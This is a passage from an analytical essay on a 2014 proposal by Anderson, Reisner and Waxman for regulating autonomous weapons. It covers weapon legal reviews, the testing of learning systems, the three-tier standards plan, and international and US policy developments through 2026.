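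This supports the paper's claim that legality depends on the environment, but it also makes that claim more demanding than it sounds. A weapon that does very well in a trial with equal numbers of tanks and trucks may be useless in traffic. The law sets no minimum percentage, but Schmitt and Thurnher's rule of thumb is that a weapon should hold fire when a reasonable attacker would be too uncertain to shoot. It is hard to imagine a reasonable attacker firing at vehicles that are as likely as not to be civilian, at least without some pressing military need.

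The calculation doesn't account for how the error rate changes from place to place. Some anti-tank weapons can mistake construction or farm machinery for armour, as Wood notes, so one building site could produce many false flags. The calculation also leaves out people near a vehicle that the sensor has flagged correctly. If a real tank stands beside a full bus, the attacker still has to decide whether the expected deaths are excessive, and proportionality has no accepted formula for that.

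A weapon may also move from one setting to another. The ICRC (2026) wrote in March that armed forces generally use autonomous weapons where there are no civilians, against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, but that these limits are loosening. A legal opinion on using a weapon in the desert can therefore go out of date even if the weapon doesn't change.

### Reviewing the weapon before use

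Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. During the drafting of the Protocol, some States proposed an international mechanism to assess new weapons, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*. The proposal won little support, so each State reviews its own weapons.

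Anderson, Reisner and Waxman want lawyers involved from the start of design. The lawyers would work with engineers and military operators, who know where the weapon is likely to be used and what its users can manage. Together they would turn legal duties into requirements that engineers can measure and test. They would review the weapon during acquisition and again at later stages.

A reviewer who wanted nine in ten of the invented sensor's flags to be right could forbid its use where civilian vehicles outnumber military ones by more than about ten to one. Engineers can measure the error rate, and commanders can try to estimate the mix of vehicles. But the law doesn't set the nine-in-ten figure, so a reviewer who turns a legal duty into a test has to choose how much risk civilians should bear.

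It is also unclear how much of this a review should cover. Schmitt and Thurnher say that reviewers normally leave proportionality and precautions aside, because both depend on the circumstances of an attack. Such a review would give a commander little guidance on when to trust the weapon. Buchan's study of AI reviews in general, *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026), puts more weight on the words "some or all circumstances". He argues that if a weapon is lawful only in some conditions, the reviewer must say which. His example is an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer would give commanders a checklist. Australia's 2024 guide, which Buchan quotes, lets reviewers approve a weapon with "employment considerations"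 of this kind. This is close to what Anderson, Reisner and Waxman hoped for.

### Who has to carry out reviews?

The article is inconsistent about whether customary law requires legal reviews of weapons. The authors propose an international instrument confirming that autonomous weapons are subject to "the customary law requirements of legal review". Yet in a footnote they could not point to an official American or Israeli view on each aspect of whether that duty is customary. According to them, scholars widely regard the duty as customary for new weapons but disagree about new methods of warfare. Both States have long reviewed their weapons, though not necessarily because they think the law requires it.

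Later statements make the problem worse. Buchan quotes the United States as saying that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law" and that it conducts reviews as a matter of policy. In 2016 Israel praised reviews as the best way to make sure that a State uses only lawful weapons, but did not call them a customary duty. The United States would therefore have to reverse its stated position to support an instrument that affirmed such a duty, and the instrument would not simply confirm existing law.

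Another possible basis for a duty to review weapons is Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, under which States undertake to respect the Conventions and ensure respect for them. Buchan thinks this requires a review before a weapon reaches the battlefield, but not during study and development. Schmitt and Thurnher likewise think customary law requires States outside the Protocol only to check a weapon before use. American policy goes further and calls for one review before formal development and another before fielding. For States outside the Protocol, the early involvement of lawyers that Anderson, Reisner and Waxman recommend is therefore more good policy than legal duty.

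Even the States that are bound may not comply. The Protocol has more than 170 parties, but Buchan cites a 2019 figure of fewer than 20 countries known to review new weapons. Some of the others may do so in secret. Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to know how rigorous a review was, or whether it took place. There are signs of more openness, such as Australia's published guide and a 2022 paper on good practices by six States, including the United States. Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, argue that States can build confidence by explaining when they review weapons and against which standards, while keeping individual results secret. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman said much the same about national policies in general.

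### Testing systems that learn and change

In 2014 Anderson, Reisner and Waxman cited a Red Cross report that there were no standard methods for testing autonomous weapons. They proposed closer cooperation between lawyers, engineers and the military. Twelve years later, Goussac and Liivoja, writing about military AI in general, find that established test methods are still not easy to apply to it. An AI system may perform worse when conditions differ from its training data, and an enemy may have tampered with that data in ways ordinary tests miss. The manufacturer often has the information a reviewer needs but may want to keep it as a trade secret.

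It can also be impossible to explain why a system behaves as it does. Buchan warns that without an explanation, a good test record may be "more luck than judgement". Anderson, Reisner and Waxman addressed this problem in 2014, arguing that soldiers already use equipment whose inner workings they do not understand, and need only a general grasp of what it can and cannot do. Wood similarly says that a weapon has to be predictable enough for the particular mission. These replies work well for a system that is opaque but stable, because repeated tests can show how it behaves even if nobody can explain it. They do not help much with a system that keeps learning after the tests, since the weapon in the field is no longer quite the one the reviewers examined. Buchan would restrict such a weapon to stable surroundings or keep it under direct human control, and refuse approval if that is not enough.

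Ordinary software updates raise the same problem. Schmitt and Thurnher say that any significant modification requires a new review, and Buchan proposes a similar test of material change. Under his test, making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count, but altering defensive software so that it pursues an enemy into the enemy's own network would. Australia's guide goes further and extends the review of autonomous weapons throughout their service. The example of the invented sensor suggests that Australia's approach is better. If retraining raised the sensor's rate of false flags from 1% to 2%, its function would look the same, but among a thousand civilian vehicles the share of its flags that were correct would fall from 49% to 32%. Reviewers would notice only if they measured the error rate after each update.

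Anderson, Reisner and Waxman also wanted standards that would still be useful in ten, twenty or thirty years. General rules can last that long, but what counts as complying with them changes. Schmitt and Thurnher observe that many of the bombs dropped from high altitude in the Second World War would count as indiscriminate today, because weapons have become so much more accurate. The acceptable error rate for an autonomous weapon would presumably also fall as the technology improves, so a lasting standard would have to specify how to measure errors and leave the permitted rate open to revision.

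Goussac and Liivoja argue that even with better testing, a review cannot by itself settle how much human involvement the law should require or which uses States should forbid, because it only applies existing law to one State's weapon. Anderson and colleagues expected States to compare their internal standards and gradually turn them into shared rules. Reviews can supply the experience States need to do this, as Goussac and Liivoja agree, but only if governments are willing to discuss what they have learned.

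## The three-tier proposal and what States have done since

Anderson, Reisner and Waxman want standards to develop at three levels at the same time (international, national, and industry and military) to get governments to compare what they have learned. They call the plan "primarily procedural". It mostly covers who should write the rules and when, and presents the rules themselves mainly as questions and examples.

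### What each tier contains

At the international level, Anderson and colleagues expect States to need an instrument eventually, which could be anything from a treaty to an endorsed manual. At a minimum, it would confirm that the existing law of war governs autonomous weapons, that these weapons are not inherently illegal, and that States must review them. A fuller version would tell commanders what they must know and ask before using such a weapon in a given situation. The authors do not list these questions, but their account of targeting law suggests that a commander would ask whether civilians are likely to be present, what the attack would gain, what the surroundings are like and what the weapon cannot do.

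The instrument could also contain design rules, such as requirements for a human override, self-neutralisation or a minimum standard of sensing. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman offer these as possibilities that States might adopt for policy reasons even where the law does not require them.

At the national tier, the authors argue that every State, especially those already developing autonomous weapons, should write its own rules on the same two subjects, commanders' decisions and weapon design. They accept that many details will stay secret, but they urge governments to publish their general policies and share best practices.

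In the remaining tier, companies, including component makers, learn which systems they should not build, and militaries work out operating procedures and rules of engagement. Both groups would mostly carry out rules made at the higher levels, but Anderson, Reisner and Waxman want them in the discussions there because they are often the only ones who understand the practical problems.

The article's abstract describes a narrower plan. Its national tier covers only weapons reviews, which States would develop and discuss with one another, and its tier for companies and militaries would bring lawyers into every stage of design and testing. The abstract also describes States converging over "a long period" of developing the weapons, while the body refers only to "a period".

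### Practice first, a treaty later

The plan depends on the order of its steps. Each military first writes standards for its own weapons, which it needs for reviews and training. Governments then compare these standards in informal talks, and where several of them have reached the same answer, others begin to expect it. States write that answer into an instrument only once their practice has largely converged. Anderson and colleagues favor waiting because States are unlikely to keep to an instrument that does not match what they already do, and because formal negotiations that begin too early tend to lock governments into rigid positions.

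The instrument could be a new treaty, a protocol to the CCW or a manual, and the authors lean towards a manual. Their model is the *Tallinn Manual* of 2013, edited by Michael Schmitt, whose legal analysis they largely follow. In that non-binding manual, legal experts commissioned by a NATO cyber defence centre set out how existing international law applies to cyber warfare. For the new manual, the authors would want States to take part more directly and to endorse the result.

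A manual suits an unsettled subject because its writers can record a disagreement without resolving it. Endorsement by States would give it more authority but would also bring back some of the bargaining that Anderson, Reisner and Waxman want to avoid, since governments would argue over the wording.

Anderson, Reisner and Waxman also say that the chance to set rules before armies field these weapons in large numbers is "probably short-lived". This is in tension with codifying only after years of experience, because by then the weapons will be in wide use and each army will have equipment and habits to protect. The authors' answer is to advance all three tiers in parallel, so that national policies and military procedures apply while the international instrument is still some way off. That works for a State that writes a careful policy but does nothing about States that write none, and those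 States are the main reason for wanting an international rule.

### Standards that nobody chose

Practice can also lower standards without anyone deciding to lower them. Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, two scholars of international relations, made this objection in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Changing Norms in International Relations* (2018). They argue that the ways militaries develop and use autonomous weapons can establish what counts as appropriate without public debate. They are writing about these weapons in general, but the gradual convergence that the 2014 article recommends is open to the same objection.

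Suppose a navy requires that an operator be able to veto every shot from a ship's defensive gun. The operator has ten seconds to decide when the incoming missiles are slow. Faster missiles cut this to two seconds, but the navy does not change its written rule. Other navies buy the gun and copy the procedure. After some years, "human supervision" at sea normally means having two seconds to veto a shot, and States that then codify existing practice will adopt that standard even though no government ever proposed it.

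One reply is that lax practice does not become customary law without a sense of legal duty. But that requirement also makes it harder for good practice to become law, and expectations can shape what armies do without being law. A better reply is that militaries will develop these habits whether or not anyone adopts the proposal. Treaty talks would not stop them in the meantime, and the proposal at least calls for governments to disclose their practice. Practice can also raise standards, as it did with the accuracy of bombing.

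The strength of this reply depends on how much governments disclose. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman call for "sufficiently transparent" sharing of information, yet they accept secrecy about military capabilities and practices. A navy would keep details like the operator's two seconds secret.

### Twelve years of international talks

In 2019 the CCW's parties endorsed guiding principles developed by their group of governmental experts, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records. These principles are a non-binding version of the minimal instrument that Anderson, Reisner and Waxman proposed. They state that the law of armed conflict applies fully to autonomous weapons, that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that States must determine whether international law prohibits a new weapon. The main thing missing is a statement that the weapons are not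 inherently illegal.

In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is also non-binding. It covers some of the fuller content Anderson, Reisner and Waxman had in mind, including legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, training, testing and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than fifty States endorsed it, though not Russia or China.

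Events up to this point fitted the theory of gradual convergence well, but support for informal pledges then fell. More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed the document from the 2024 Seoul summit on responsible military AI, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Pandey (2026) reported in *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* that only 35 of 85 participating countries signed at the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, and that the United States and China declined. The United Nations held its first informal exchange on military AI in Geneva that June, but the United States did not attend, according to Klare (2026) in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) described the exchange as a possible permanent forum, but warned that the great powers were reluctant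 to make norms together.

These meetings do not fit the authors' explanation of deadlock well. They were informal and voluntary, and involved no treaty negotiations. If major powers withdraw even from such talks, starting formal negotiations too early cannot be the only thing that makes positions rigid.

The CCW's expert group worked more slowly but made more progress. In 2023 the parties told it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging what kind of instrument, according to the official United Nations record (2025). The group's Dutch chair circulated a draft and revised it from 2024 onwards. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 States took that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

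The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, including the agreed definition and the call for human judgement and control. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting*, which is otherwise scathing about the CCW, credits the talks with a shared understanding that States should prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman hoped for this kind of convergence, and States reached it through discussion, without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

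It is less clear how far the convergence goes. Turkey put on record that the report's references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards and do not require constant, direct human control. It added that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument, according to a United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), by contrast, treats the same report as a sufficient foundation for negotiating such an instrument. The report is probably the closest thing so far to a State-endorsed version of the authors' manual. But because every State had to accept its wording, States expressed their disagreements in statements like Turkey's.

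### The conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference then had to decide what to do with the report. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and that a dozen States backed a one-year deadline. Løvold's account reflects a preference for a treaty. According to a Swiss news report excerpted by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, nearly 100 countries favoured negotiating a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons, and the United States was among those that opposed a specific mandate to do so.

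The supporters made concessions through the last night to win over Russia and the United States. According to Løvold, the planned "protocol" became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At around two in the morning, the draft still contained a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were removed by half past three. The conference settled on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which leaves open whether the instrument will be binding and allows any State to block the result.

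The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the proceedings, called this a significant step forward. That somewhat overstates the result, but States did agree to draft something, which they had not done in 2014. The outcome also matches the article in containing no ban or moratorium and in leaving room for a protocol that largely codifies existing law.

An earlier draft came closer still, because its new text would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". Løvold presents this as the result of the United States and Russia gradually weakening the proposal, but Anderson, Reisner and Waxman would probably have welcomed it. Russia's delegation, however, reportedly had no instructions to accept any negotiations, and a State that will not negotiate can block the modest codification the three wanted as easily as the ban they opposed.

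States can get round the veto. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, Article 8 of the CCW lets any State propose a new protocol, and if at least 65 of the 128 parties agree, a negotiating conference open to all States follows. The supporters in November may well have been numerous enough. Russia and the United States could still refuse to join the resulting treaty, which would give them the advantage over its members that the authors feared in 2014. Supporters would have to hope that the treaty changed what outsiders regard as normal, a hope similar to the one the authors rely on for their own shared standards.

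### National policies

*Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapons* uses the US Directive of 2012 as its model of a national policy. The Defense Department reissued the directive in January 2023 as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, and it has changed less than its added length suggests. Breaking Defense reported that it grew from 15 pages to 24, with a flowchart for officials deciding whether a weapon may proceed, a working group to oversee the process and a set of ethical principles. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented it, told Breaking Defense that it was "not a major policy change" and prohibited no particular weapon. Human Rights Watch objected that the department had again failed to clarify what "appropriate levels of human judgment" meant.

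Anderson, Reisner and Waxman wanted States to publish general policies. The United States has done so, but it has said little about how it applies its policy on autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of questions to the Defense Department about how it was carrying out its reviews of these weapons. In June 2026 the department was still largely silent, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Other governments can read the American standard, but they cannot see which weapons have met it or how strictly officials interpret it. This makes it hard for them to converge on American practice, or to notice if it becomes less strict.

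On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the Directive within 90 days and to review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to warn the defense secretary against a rushed revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline.

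A yearly review fits the authors' view that standards should change with the technology, but it gives each administration a regular chance to loosen them. It also makes the Directive a weak basis for customary law, because a government that can rewrite its rules in 90 days is treating them as policy rather than as a legal duty.

A statute would be harder to change. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement and spell out part of what it involves (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). People would have to be able to supervise the weapon and intervene or stop it, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. This is essentially Anderson, Reisner and Waxman's override, plus evidence that investigators could use afterwards. The committee also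 wanted a register of failures and near misses. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate text would become law.

Britain's Ministry of Defence said in 2022 that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. It also said that weapons which select and attack targets need "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase that is close to the American formula and just as open to interpretation. Australia's 2024 guide to weapons reviews is more useful to other governments because it sets out a procedure they can copy.

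### Companies and armed forces

Drones now carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, according to CSIS, and software that recognises targets is already routine there. Most of these drones are not autonomous, and a typical strike takes three to six people for each drone that hits its target. CSIS is inconsistent about Russia's progress. It writes in one place that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on individual drones, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Either way, the short-lived opportunity that Anderson, Reisner and Waxman described is nearly over, if not already over.

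The United States is preparing to use such weapons on a large scale. The Pentagon group responsible for autonomous warfare began in late 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for fiscal year 2027 was roughly $54 billion, according to CSIS. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that a new Autonomous Warfare Command is due to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027.

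The U.S. Department of Defense's 2023 Directive sets standards for this tier, requiring a weapon to have shown that it performs reliably under realistic conditions. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman thought that cooperation between developers and militaries on testing would be critical. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds, as Liang notes, while the Senate's draft would make the same office responsible for checking autonomous weapons. A much smaller office seems unlikely to be able to test far more weapons as thoroughly.

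Anderson, Reisner and Waxman expected standards to flow down from governments to companies, and did not discuss companies with stricter limits than their government's. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and in domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions". In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already ordered vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The president's June memorandum went further and ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026).

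"Any lawful use" fits the article's principle that compliance with the law of armed conflict is what matters. It fits less well with the authors' reason for including companies, that developers often understand the technology's problems better than anyone else. Under the new terms, a developer can still say that a model is too unreliable to choose targets, but the government can use it for that anyway if the use is lawful.

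### Resemblance and influence

Much of what States have done resembles the article's advice, particularly the 2019 principles and the published national policies, but this does not show that officials used the article. The Directive came first, and the idea that existing law governs new weapons is older still. Former American and Israeli officials were also likely to reach conclusions similar to those of the government lawyers they had worked with. Evidence of influence would be something like a delegation's working paper that relies on the article, or an official's account of having used it.
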